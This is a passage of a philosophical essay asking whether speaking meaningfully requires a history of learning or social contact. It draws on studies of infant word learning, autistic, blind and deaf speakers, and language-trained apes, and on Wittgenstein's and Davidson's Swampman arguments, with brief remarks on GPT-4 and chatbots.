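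Two other studies connect attention with vocabulary. In *Joint Attention and Early Language* (1986), Tomasello and Farrar filmed 24 children playing with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. Children had larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers talked more about things the children were already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers more often named things to redirect their attention. In *The Development of Gaze Following and Its Relation to Language* (2005), Brooks and Meltzoff had an adult turn towards one of two objects with her eyes either open or closed. Infants of 10 and 11 months followed the turn more often when her eyes were open, but nine-month-olds did not. Infants who followed the turn more often at 10 or 11 months tended to score higher on language at 18 months.

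These are correlations, and a bright or sociable child might be ahead in both respects. Tomasello and Farrar also ran a small experiment, in which ten 17-month-olds learned new words better when an adult named what they were already attending to. This is good evidence that attention matters, but it fits the theory a little awkwardly, because when the adult follows the child's attention, the child hardly has to work out the adult's intention.

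Baldwin's results are harder to explain without intentions, though it may be possible. Grice pointed out that spots can mean measles without anyone meaning anything by them. Infants could likewise treat an adult's gaze as a sign of which object a word goes with, without knowing what the adult is trying to do. A voice from behind a screen might also distract them from the toy. Even if infants do read intentions, these experiments only show what they rely on when they can watch a speaker, and they may be able to learn in other ways. Blind children, for example, learn to talk without following anyone's gaze.

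### Words meant for somebody else

In the experiments so far, the adult was usually talking to the child. In *Learning Words Through Overhearing* (2001), Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan tested whether this matters. Children aged about two and a half learned new words for objects and actions equally well whether an adult taught them directly or they overheard her using the words with another adult. Children just over two also managed this with objects, but the results for actions were less clear. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* tested 64 toddlers and found that onlookers did better than children whom the speaker addressed, both live and on video.

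Learning from overheard speech is unusually easy in the laboratory, however. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, point out that in such studies the child typically has one word to learn, the adults stress and repeat it, often while pointing, and there is not much else to look at. At home, the amount of speech that adults direct to children predicts how fast their vocabulary grows, but researchers have not found the same for the amount that children could overhear.

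Foushee and Srinivasan therefore went to a Tseltal Maya community in Chiapas, Mexico, where mothers carry their infants on their backs for most of the day and seldom talk to them. By one estimate, Tseltal children under three hear less than four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes an hour addressed to others. If children learned words mainly from speech directed to them, these infants should have known very few.

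The 21 infants who took part were 5 to 15 months old, and none could walk yet. Each sat on its mother's lap in front of two screens showing, say, a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed so that she couldn't give the answer away, and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, such as "Look at the corn." A camera recorded where the infant looked. On average, a picture's share of the looking time was about 12 percentage points higher when the mother named it than when she named the picture next to it. This difference was positive for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the 21 infants. The scores were in the same range as those from an American study using the same method, though Foushee and Srinivasan did not set out to compare the two populations.

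The infants might still have learned these nouns from the little speech addressed to them, so a second experiment used four respectful terms that Tseltal adults use to greet each other but never to greet babies. The infants saw two faces, such as an old woman's and a young man's, and heard the greeting for one of them. The evidence from this experiment is weaker. Eleven of the 15 infants with usable pairs of trials looked more at the matching face, but the average effect across infants was not statistically significant. A different analysis, which could use more of the trials, did find that infants looked more at the matching face after hearing the greeting. The two faces always differed in both age and sex, so an infant could have matched the greeting to the face by knowing only that the term is used for women, or only that it is used for old people.

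Still, this is good evidence that infants can start learning words without much speech directed to them. It doesn't count against Tomasello's theory, since an infant looking over her mother's shoulder can see who is speaking, to whom, and often what about. Perhaps she works out what the speaker is trying to tell the other person. The evidence also doesn't show that overhearing would be enough to learn a whole language, because adults speak to Tseltal children more once they can walk, and the experiments tested only recognition of a few words.

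### Languages learned from screens

Children can't join in a conversation on television. Toddlers can learn words from it, but children under two learn them less well than from a person in the room, according to *I'm Doing Better on My Own*. Older children have less trouble. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review covering ages 3 to 11, describes many experiments in which children who watched a programme containing certain words knew more of them afterwards than children who watched a version without those words or no programme.

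The usual evidence that children can't learn a whole language from television, rather than a few dozen words, comes from Sachs and colleagues (1981), who studied hearing children whose deaf parents had tried to give them spoken English through radio and television. Kissine reports that the children had severe delays. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites the same research for the stronger conclusion that children cannot acquire a language from television. But a severe delay doesn't show that acquisition is impossible, and families like these are too few and too unusual to settle the question.

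Some autistic children, unlike these children, seem to have learned a language without conversation, though it was a second language. Kissine and colleagues studied five autistic boys in Tunisia, aged 5 to 10, who spontaneously spoke Standard Arabic. Tunisians speak a quite different, colloquial Arabic in everyday life and use the standard variety for formal and mostly written purposes, so children normally master it only after long instruction at school. The boys used its case endings, negations and verb forms correctly, including ones that colloquial Tunisian lacks. Nobody around them spoke it in conversation. Kissine concludes that they must have learned it from cartoons and other television programmes, because at their age they had no other possible source.

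Kissine also describes a twelve-year-old, B, from a French-speaking family in Belgium. B loved watching English videos online and insisted on speaking only English to his family and schoolmates, though none of his caregivers reported using English with him. He was behind for his age on a standardised test of understanding, producing and repeating sentences, but his scores in English and French were identical. In another case, a Bulgarian girl known as EV had learned impressive German from television by the age of nine. She seemed to enjoy the language's structure more than the chance to talk to anyone.

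### Kissine's argument against intention-based theories

Autistic people have lifelong difficulty taking other people's perspectives, yet most of them learn to talk. Kissine argues that this is a serious problem for theories such as Tomasello's. If children start learning language by working out what speakers intend, autistic children's progress in language should depend on how severe their social difficulties are. Some studies find such a link, but in several other large studies social skills did not systematically predict later language, particularly once the researchers accounted for non-verbal intelligence. There is also no clear evidence that training autistic children in joint attention improves their vocabulary or grammar.

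Experiments like Baldwin's support the same conclusion. Many studies find that when an adult names one toy while an autistic child is looking at another, the child attaches the word to the toy he is looking at. Yet the autistic children in these studies know as many words as the comparison children. Kissine infers that autistic children can reach a similar vocabulary without relying on joint attention. But the researchers matched the groups by vocabulary, so the studies don't show that autistic children learn words as quickly, or that most of them reach a similar vocabulary.

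Kissine suggests that some autistic children learn mainly by detecting patterns. They seem to be as good as other children at picking up statistical regularities without trying, and some are exceptionally alert to detail. Many repeat whole stretches of speech from cartoons or videos, and the repetition often develops into sentences of their own. Such a child would treat speech as something with a structure to discover, not as an attempt to tell him anything.

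An obvious objection is that autistic children often have trouble learning to talk. By Kissine's own figures, at least half start considerably late, usually after age three, and around 30% never achieve functional speech. *The constructionist approach offers a useful lens on language learning* (2021), a reply to Kissine, argues that a reduced interest in other people's attention and intentions should hold back early language, and that ample evidence shows that it does. It also says that it is unsurprising if children learn some of a second language from videos. Kissine agrees that early social difficulties probably cause the delays, but he denies that they explain how the children who learn to talk do so.

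The screen learners had grown up among people who talked, and B at least already knew French when he was tested. He could have learned from other people what words are and what people do with them before he watched an English video. In that case he only had to learn how this is done in English, as the Hungarian reader did from her books. But "some second language" understates what the Tunisian boys learned, since they had mastered grammar that most Tunisian children need years of school to learn. It is hard to see how reading other people's intentions, which these children find so difficult, could have contributed to that.

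Whether such children also need some innate knowledge of grammar is a separate dispute. *Widening Inborn Constraints for Language Ability* (2021) holds that non-social learning in autism is a strong argument for innate knowledge. *Is mind-reading essential to language-learning and use?* accepts that autistic people may learn language by finding its rules, without social help, but does not take this as support for innate knowledge. It adds that learning this way might not equip someone to coax or cajole other people. A person may therefore know a language's structure without being able to do some of the things people do with it.

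The children who learned from screens did so without taking part in conversation, but they had more than the words to learn from. A cartoon shows characters looking at things, chasing them and shouting about them, so a child can often see what the words are about.

### What children need and what meaning requires

Other people make language much easier for most infants to learn, especially in the first two years. This is probably for several reasons, including the chance to read a speaker's intentions. Children do not seem to need speech addressed to them to learn their first words. It is still unknown whether a child could learn a *first* language entirely from recordings. Raising a child that way to find out would be unethical, and the children who came closest, those with deaf parents, did badly.

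If children could not learn to talk from recordings alone, that would not support the constitutive claim, which is that speakers who learned this way would mean nothing *however well* they talked. There would be no such speakers, so we could not ask whether they meant what they said. Kissine compares social skills to executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. Poor executive functions certainly hold back language, but as far as he knows, no theory makes them the core ingredient of human language. He thinks we should say the same about social skills.

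The measurements couldn't settle the question either. Psychologists count head turns, looks and correct sentences in the same way whatever the child's past, and B's examiners used the same scale for his English as for his French. If someone insisted that B's French sentences had meaning and his English ones did not, we couldn't refute them by pointing to his identical scores. We would reply that B is obviously saying something when he talks to his brother in English, but that is a judgement about meaning, not a result of the test.

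Once we make that judgement, cases like B's count against the version of the constitutive claim on which a speaker needs conversation in each language separately. They don't count against the once-in-a-lifetime version, because B had conversed with people since he was small. A defender of that version could adopt Tomasello's theory and add that a child's words mean something only because joint attention first brought her into a shared practice of using them. That may be true, but experiments on how children enter the practice can't show that there is no other way to enter it.

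## Do people and animals with unusual histories mean what they say?

Some people and animals learned to communicate without something that meaning might require. People born blind talk about colours they have never seen. Many autistic children speak partly in phrases they have copied whole from other people, and some deaf children grow up without any language they can perceive. Researchers have taught apes to use signs or symbols, by various methods. If one of these speakers still means something, meaning doesn't require whatever that speaker missed.

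Such cases can refute requirements only one at a time. Even if blind people can mean what they say without sight, and deaf children can without a community's words, it doesn't follow that a speaker could mean what they say with neither, because each group may have compensated with something the other lacked. The cases are more useful against a definite claim, such as that nobody can mean anything by "red" without having seen red, than against the vaguer claim that a speaker needs *some* contact with things or people.

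### Blind speakers' colour words

The claim about "red" influenced early educational psychologists. According to Bedny (2019), they followed philosophers such as John Locke and called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms" because they thought the words were meaningless.

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, describe three blind children whom they followed from about 18 months to five years. After a mild delay, the children's speech developed normally. To find out what "look" meant to one of them, a three-year-old, Landau and Gleitman gave the same instructions to her and to four blindfolded sighted children her age.

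All the children tapped or banged a table when told to touch it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When an adult told her to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when the adult said that now she could look, she explored its surfaces. So she took "look", when applied to herself, to mean something like "explore by touch". She also knew that her mother looked at things in a different way. She put an object in her mother's hand when asked to let her mother touch it, but usually held it up at a distance when asked to let her mother *see* it. To stop her mother seeing it, she put her own body in the way.

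To find out how the girl had learned this, Landau and Gleitman went through 15 hours of videotape of her mother talking to her. They first guessed that the mother said "look" when something was within the girl's reach. She did, but she used nearly all her common verbs at such moments. The sentences around the verbs were more distinctive. For example, the mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Landau and Gleitman argue that the girl combined clues from sentence structure with what was going on around her. Text is full of clues from sentence structure, but the girl could also touch things, such as a table.

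Colour is a harder test than looking, because "red" has no close counterpart in touch, as "look" does. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes an experiment by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues with 20 adults who were blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. When asked for a common colour of bananas, only half the blind participants said yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought two strawberries or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two books were. The blind group was slightly less sure than the sighted group about real fruit and other natural things.

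Participants might have learned these opinions one at a time, so Kim and colleagues also invented an island with objects that nobody had ever seen, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. The two groups judged these objects very similarly, and they also gave very similar explanations of why real things have the colours they do. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility.

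In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it. Locke would have expected the opposite, that a blind person would memorise that tomatoes are red but understand nothing deeper about colour.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants were accurate about the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour probably plays a smaller part in a blind person's thinking about fruit than in a sighted person's. Still, if a blind person says that the stop sign on the corner is red when vandals have painted it green, she is wrong about its colour, and she would agree if somebody told her. This would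 be hard to explain if she meant nothing by "red".

This is good evidence that people can mean what they say without having perceived each thing they talk about. They may still need to have perceived *something*. Blind people have handled tomatoes and heard traffic, and other people have corrected their mistakes.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind adults, sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects had. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. The average correlation with a separate sighted group's estimates was 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted ones. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with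 those of either group. Like the people, it gave more colours to the objects where colour was useful, though its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far off. So a system without senses matched people's estimates fairly well, but Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasoned about what colours are for or relied on a vast memory.

One blind participant's explanation was that a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had never seen a manual, and presumably wrote this because sighted people write such things. One might conclude that a speaker who borrows phrases like this doesn't mean anything by them, as psychologists used to conclude about autistic children.

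### Copied speech

According to *Functional echolalia in autism speech* (2023), 75–80% of autistic people who speak show echolalia, the repetition of speech they have heard. *Language Acquisition and Communicative Behavior in Autism* (Prizant, 1983) quotes a definition of immediate echolalia as "the meaningless repetition" of words another person has just spoken. Most researchers at the time thought that a child who echoed a sentence had not understood it and was not trying to communicate.

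In 1981, Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan videotaped four autistic children and sorted 1,009 of their immediate echoes, repetitions of words they had just heard, by what the echoes seemed to do. Four of the seven categories involve another person. The child might be taking a turn in an exchange, naming something while gesturing at it, saying yes, or asking for something. In the other three, the child seemed to be rehearsing the words before responding, steering their own movements, or speaking with no apparent purpose, often when frightened or in pain. A later analysis sorted almost 400 delayed echoes, phrases that a child had heard some time before, into 14 categories, including protests and calls for attention.

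Prizant concludes that the form of an utterance, copied or newly composed, doesn't show whether there is an intention behind it. A child who can't yet build a sentence may use somebody else's as a single block, without knowing how it divides into words. Prizant mentions a child who says "Do you want a biscuit?" to ask for a biscuit. The child got the sentence from people who use it with its ordinary English meaning, to ask whether the hearer wants one.

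The example counts against the community requirement, at least for speaker meaning, because a speaker can mean something by a phrase without meaning what the people it came from mean by it. The example also suggests that the speaker need not have learned what the individual words mean.

But "communicative intent" in this research means roughly that the child used the words to get something done, which is less than Grice required. A child who has noticed that biscuits tend to follow a certain string of sounds might make those sounds without intending anyone to recognise anything. The research also covered only four children, and its categories depend on the researchers' judgement of what each child was trying to do. Prizant doesn't treat all 1,009 echoes as Gricean communication, and it would be a mistake to do so.

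Some of the children's echoes look like attempts to communicate. If they are, "it only repeats what people have said" is no reason by itself to deny that a child, or a chatbot, means anything. Prizant and Duchan were persuaded by everything the children did besides talking. A gesture at a toy helps to show that an echo is naming the toy, while the same words in a transcript alone might look meaningless. A chatbot that only produces text gives an observer no such evidence.

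### Autistic speakers and Grice's analysis

In *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers* (2003), Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin used evidence about autism to argue against Grice's account of meaning. On the usual reading of that account, a speaker who means something *intends* the hearer to *believe* that the speaker *intends* the hearer to *believe* something. Nobody could have this four-layered thought without some idea of what a belief is.

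Psychologists often test for that idea with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. In an experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985), 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was, whereas most of the younger, non-autistic children pointed to the basket. Francesca Happé (1995) later found that autistic children typically needed the verbal ability of an average nine-year-old to have an even chance of passing such tests, while other children needed that of a four-year-old, so some autistic children who talk quite well still fail.

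Glüer and Pagin's argument is roughly this:

1. If Grice is right, a speaker who means something must have thoughts about other people's thoughts.
2. Some autistic speakers lack the capacity for such thoughts, completely or to a high degree.
3. These speakers mean things by what they say.
4. So Grice is wrong.

Defenders of Grice have a reply to each premise. The Grice Club (2011), a blog, summarises a reply by a philosopher it calls Plug, who separates Grice's theory of meaning from his theory of communication and denies that autistic children's high vocabulary scores can refute the theory of meaning. Premise 3 still looks safe, because these children also ask for things and answer questions. Vocabulary scores alone wouldn't establish it, since a child could score well by knowing what words mean without meaning anything in Grice's sense.

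Premise 2 is more doubtful. To pass the test, a child has to follow the story and resist pointing at the marble, and a child who has some idea of belief might still fail at either. But a defender of Grice can't count just any idea of belief as enough, because Grice's analysis seems to need more than a vague one.

Richard Moore rejects premise 1. In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, he argues that there are "minimally Gricean acts", which have the structure Grice described but need no concept of belief, no complicated inferences about other people's goals, and no four-layered thoughts. The speaker has to produce a sign in order to get a response, and address it to somebody so that they attend to the sign and respond to it. A girl who catches her father's eye and then holds out an empty cup does both. She wants him to fill it and to notice that she is showing it to him. She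 doesn't need to know that he could believe something false.

Moore has a reason unrelated to autism for wanting this. Many people think that communicating helps children to understand other minds, which would be impossible if children had to understand other minds before they could communicate.

The girl with the cup intends her father to notice it, but it is less clear that she intends him to recognise *her intention*, as Grice's second clause requires. Moore has to answer that addressing somebody involves intending this, even for a child who couldn't put it in those terms. That seems reasonable. She might be content if her father filled the cup absent-mindedly, without realising that she had asked, but if he looked at it and did nothing, she would probably try again to make him see what she wanted.

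If either Moore or Glüer and Pagin are right, a speaker can mean things despite a poor understanding of other people's beliefs. Autistic speakers have difficulties with joint attention, so they also count against the view that meaning what you say requires an ordinary history of it, as do the children who learned from screens. But autistic children have wants of their own and families who have responded to them since birth, and neither argument shows that speakers could mean what they say without these.

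### Deaf children who invented their own signs

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs, they have no language to learn from. Many still communicate with gestures of their own, known as home sign. Landau and Gleitman mention research on such children whose gesture systems developed in ways that mirrored the usual course and timing of language learning.

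Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) compared four home signers in the United States with four in Taiwan. Children in both groups combined gestures in similar orders. For instance, they put the gesture for the thing acted on before the gesture for the action. Their strings of gestures were more like the other group's than like their own mothers', so the children can't simply have copied their mothers.

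A boy who points at a jar and then makes a twisting movement wants his mother to open it and to see that he is asking her to. He isn't deferring to anyone, because no one used the gesture before him. Grice's analysis allows for this, as the woman with the aspirin bottle showed, but she already had a language, and this boy, a home signer, has never had one. He is therefore a counterexample even to the once-in-a-lifetime version of the community requirement, if that version says a speaker must at some time have got words from people who already used them. He does meet a requirement of joint attention, since he and his mother have been looking at jars together for years.

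Begby (2023) notes in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* that some children who use home sign grow up without anything like a full linguistic repertoire.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived among hearing people. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, but the children signed to each other outside lessons, and their home signs gradually became a shared language. Younger children who joined them made it more systematic. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked 30 signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The oldest signers tended to show the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. The younger ones more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down, which they could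 combine with other signs.

The first pupils had no established sign language to learn. Their signs came to have standard meanings because the pupils kept using them to mean things to each other, so communicative intentions came before linguistic meaning.

These signers are also relevant to the argument about Grice. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that adult signers from the first group did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers who had learned a richer version of the language. Two years later, the adults had learned more signs for mental states and did better on the tests. It would be absurd to say that they had meant nothing in their earlier conversations. This supports Glüer and Pagin's third premise. It also fits Moore's account, on which people can mean what they say without being able to pass such tests.

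Deaf home signers wanted jars opened before they had a sign for opening. A language model learns to predict words first, and any goals it has must come from that training or from what follows it. We can't tell from the home signers' case whether this difference in order matters.

### Nim and Kanzi

Apes also want things before anyone teaches them signs, and researchers have used more than one method to teach them. So they are the closest precedent for asking whether the training method affects what a learner intends.

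Herbert Terrace and his colleagues raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him signs from American Sign Language by shaping his hands and rewarding him for signing. He learned about 125 signs, and the team recorded more than 19,000 combinations, some of which looked like simple sentences. But when Terrace watched the videotapes, he saw that a teacher had usually signed something just before Nim did. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) reports that only about 12% of Nim's utterances on the tapes were spontaneous, and roughly two-fifths repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed. Nim also interrupted his teachers far more than children interrupt adults. His longest utterance had 16 signs, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" before ending with "you".

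This is strong evidence that Nim had not learned grammar, which was Terrace's question, but weaker evidence about his intentions. The autistic children's echoes show that copying doesn't rule out intentions, and Nim plainly wanted the orange. We don't know whether he wanted his teacher to recognise that he was asking for it, or had only found that certain hand movements tended to get him oranges.

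Nim's behaviour also depended on the situation. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager (1989) later compared his signing in drills with his signing in relaxed conversation. In conversation he signed spontaneously much more often and interrupted less. Nim had the same past in both conditions, so some of what Terrace saw probably came from the lessons he filmed rather than from a lasting effect of how Nim had learned.

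Sue Savage-Rumbaugh thought the way an ape learned made a deeper difference. Her best-known subject, a bonobo called Kanzi, was in the room as an infant while researchers tried to teach his adoptive mother, Matata, to use a keyboard of abstract symbols. Matata learned very few. Nobody was teaching Kanzi, but when the researchers took Matata away for a while, he started using the keyboard himself, more than a hundred times on the first day. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1986) contrasted him with chimpanzees who had learned symbols through rewards. A chimpanzee who had learned to press a symbol to get a banana could still need further training to name a banana, or to respond when someone else used the symbol. Kanzi did not need separate lessons for these. In a later test he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken English requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests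 were odd ones he was unlikely to have heard before.

Kanzi differed from the trained chimpanzees in species as well as in how he learned. To separate these factors, Savage-Rumbaugh's group raised a chimpanzee, Panpanzee, together with a bonobo, and used symbols around both without drilling them. Panpanzee also learned symbols, though more slowly than the bonobo, so species is only part of the explanation. Starting young may also matter, since Matata was an adult when her lessons began.

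Kanzi and Nim also differ less than Savage-Rumbaugh's contrast suggests. Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh (1990) classified Kanzi's utterances and found that 96% were requests. Small children make plenty of requests too, but they also spend a lot of time telling people about things like dogs and aeroplanes. Kanzi learned by observation but did not develop much interest in telling people about things.

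Animals "trained with rewards" can also have very different histories. A chimpanzee called Lana learned to press symbols in the right order so that a machine would give her food or drink. Two others, Sherman and Austin, also received rewards, but in some of their tasks one had to ask the other for a tool or food. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980) then taught all three to classify symbols as standing for foods or for tools. Only Sherman and Austin could do this with symbols they had not yet classified. Perhaps what the chimpanzees had to do to earn rewards mattered more than the fact that they were rewarded.

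Whether any of these apes had communicative intentions depends on how much such intentions require. Battich (2017) explains in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?* that, on the standard reading of Grice, other primates' communication is radically different in kind from ours. On Moore's reading, an ape who gets someone's attention and then presses "grape" might have communicative intentions, whether it learned the symbol from drills or by watching.

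The ape studies suggest that training can affect what a learner uses symbols for. But the apes with different histories also differed in what they could do afterwards, such as classify a new symbol or carry out an unfamiliar request. We would expect these differences if history matters only through its effects on the present. To support the constitutive claim, we would need an ape trained like Lana who had come to do everything Kanzi could do, and a reason to say that only Kanzi meant anything by it.

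## Could a being that never learned anything mean what it says?

An ape trained like Lana that could do everything Kanzi did would be a useful test case, but nobody has one. Philosophers have imagined a better test case, a speaker who talks like everyone else but has never learned anything. An example is the duplicate in the kitchen, who says "The kettle is hot" moments after coming into existence by accident. If he means what he says, every version of the acquisition requirement is false, even the weakest, which requires only that a speaker has learned *something*.

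The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said in the *Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, that someone could conceivably understand a language without having been taught it. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that a duplicate of a person that came into being by chance would mean anything by what it said.

### Wittgenstein on teaching

Wittgenstein considers a water diviner who says he feels in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. Wittgenstein is inclined to reply that he doesn't know what this means, and asks how the man learned to use "three feet" for a feeling. Suppose the diviner says that he never learned to, and that the words come to mind when his hands feel tense in a certain way. Wittgenstein accepts this as a perfectly good explanation of what the diviner means. So Wittgenstein's question about learning was a request for an explanation, which the diviner could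 give without having learned to use the words this way.

His next example is a pupil whose teacher repeatedly points to a yellow patch and says "yellow", then tells him to choose a yellow ball from a bag. When the pupil takes one, perhaps he just hears the words and takes it, without first imagining something yellow and looking for a ball to match. After all, the teacher could have told him to *imagine* a yellow patch, and nobody supposes that he would first have to imagine another yellow patch as a pattern.

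Wittgenstein thinks we can look at the teaching of a language in two ways. It may have been a drill that set up a connection in the pupil, like the wire between a switch and a bulb. In that case the drill caused him to obey, and it is only a hypothesis that nothing else could have had the same effect. Someone who had never been taught the language could conceivably go through all the processes of understanding and obeying, though Wittgenstein admits that this sounds "extremely paradoxical".

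Or the teaching may have given the pupil a rule that he uses when he obeys. He might have a chart with colour words next to coloured squares, run his finger from "yellow" to the right square, and look for a ball of that colour. The rule is part of what he does only because he has the chart in his hand now. He could use the chart in the same way if he had found it in the street. Wittgenstein concludes that teaching, considered as the history behind what we do later, "drops out of our considerations", and that a rule "does not act at a distance".

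He thinks we resist this because we confuse reasons with causes. Suppose a teacher holds up a piece of paper, calls its colour "red", and later asks a pupil to paint a red patch. If someone asks the pupil why he painted it that colour, he can give a reason by holding up the paper and showing that the colours match. Or he can give a cause by saying that ever since the lesson this colour has come to mind when he hears the word, though he could be wrong about that. People who think that nobody could obey without a lesson treat the lesson as a reason, a step the pupil must have gone through to arrive at the colour. But chains of reasons come to an end, so there is nothing absurd about someone obeying the order without a reason for how he does it.

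This is a good argument that meaning doesn't require *teaching*, but it less clearly covers the duplicate, because Wittgenstein's untaught person may have seen yellow things all his life and heard people talk about them. Wittgenstein also says that the life of a sign is its use. In a later passage, which Davidson quotes, he treats obeying a rule as a custom and asks whether one man could do it just once in his life. A being who is one minute old has no customs of his own, though he may fit into other people's.

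### Swampman

Davidson tells the best-known story about such a being in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and writes what look like philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

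Davidson says that there is one all the same. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean "house" by the sound "house", because he did not learn it in a context that would give it that meaning, "or any meaning at all". The argument, spread over several pages, is roughly this:

1. What a speaker means by a word depends partly on the circumstances in which the speaker learned and used it.
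2. All thought and language must have a foundation in direct historical connections of this kind, between the speaker and things in the world.
3. Swampman has no such connections when he walks out of the swamp.
4. So he means nothing by the sounds he makes, and has no thoughts.

The third premise is true by the terms of the story. The first comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A woman on Earth and her physical double on Twin Earth both say "Here's a glass of water", and neither knows any chemistry. Putnam held that they mean different things, because one learned the word around water and the other around the lookalike. Davidson agrees, and compares this to sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun caused it in only one of them, only that person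 is sunburned.

The sunburn comparison gives Davidson an answer to Wittgenstein. Last week's burn is still sunburn even if the sun is no longer acting on it, and a childhood lesson can be part of what makes a sound a word for houses without doing anything now. But the comparison doesn't show that meaning is like sunburn. "Sunburn" is a word for a condition with a certain cause, and the question at issue is whether "meaning something" is too.

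Twin Earth doesn't establish the second premise either. It suggests that different histories can give a word different meanings, but that is compatible with a word having a meaning without a history. Davidson supports the second premise by considering how anyone could find out what a speaker means. If only the sight of the moon causes someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". (He allows that people can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, if other words connect them with things.) This is a sensible way to interpret a speaker, but Swampman would also accept the sentence whenever he saw the moon, even on his first night.

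A less extreme case separates the history of a word from the history of a thought. Imagine a pill that gives a woman who speaks only Hungarian the brain connections of someone fluent in English. She then tells her brother, "The kettle is hot". She has no history with these English words, so Davidson's remark about "house" seems to imply that she means nothing by them. This is hard to believe, since she has known about kettles for forty years. Davidson's own view of communication suggests a better answer, because it gives a central place to how a speaker intends her hearer to interpret her. She already has thoughts about kettles, so she can intend her brother to interpret her as talking about one. If that is right, a speaker can mean something by a word she has no history with, provided she has the thought she is using it to express, and any doubt about whether Swampman means what he says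 should be a doubt about his thoughts.

### Two speakers and a table

Davidson later gave a separate argument that thought requires other people, most fully in "The Second Person" (1992), reprinted in the same collection. It starts with a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings, and a child who has learned to say "table" near tables. We say that the dog is responding to the bell. But it would also salivate without a bell if the same vibrations reached its ears, or if the same activity occurred in its nerves. Davidson asks why we don't say that it is responding to those instead.

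Davidson's answer is that *we* find one ringing of the bell similar to another. In the child's case there are three patterns of similarity. Tables seem alike to the child, they seem alike to us, and so do the sounds the child makes near them. If we draw one line from the child towards the cause of its response and another from ourselves towards the cause of ours, the lines meet at the table. He calls this triangulation, and argues from it roughly as follows:

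1. A creature can't mean or think anything about tables unless its responses are to tables, as opposed to something else in the same chain of causes.
2. Nothing about a creature on its own settles which of these it is responding to. There has to be a second creature that responds both to the tables and to the first creature.
3. A speaker also needs the *concept* of a table, and so needs to understand that one can take something for a table and be wrong.
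4. Only communication with somebody else about a shared world can provide that understanding.
5. So nobody can mean or think anything without having communicated with somebody else.

The two speakers could use different languages, such as English and Sherpa, as long as each understood the other. If the argument works, something like joint attention is part of what meaning is, as well as a help in learning language.

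Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends the conclusion but thinks Davidson's question about the dog is the easier of two. Even a creature on its own can respond to things at a distance. However, it can't settle which *aspect* of them its words are for. A word used in front of a table could be for the table or for its colour, shape or surface. If someone who had always been alone settled this however she liked, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and she would have no standard by which she could be wrong. Two people who disagree about what is in front of them can settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to either one.

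In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) objects that a person can discover their own mistakes alone. He imagines seeing a man on a hillside, walking closer for two minutes, and finding a small withered tree. He has to give up one of his beliefs to keep them consistent, and if he has the concept of a false belief, he has a use for it here without anyone to talk to. Verheggen could reply that the second look only gives him another opinion. But the tree won't return his greeting whatever he believes, so he can't settle the matter however he likes.

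Ludwig also questions whether the communication must already have happened. We judge which concepts people have by what they can do with them, so even if the concept of error does require language, the ability to communicate may be enough. Ludwig doesn't claim to have settled this, but if the ability is enough, Swampman satisfies the requirement before he has met anyone.

### Would an interpreter find anything missing?

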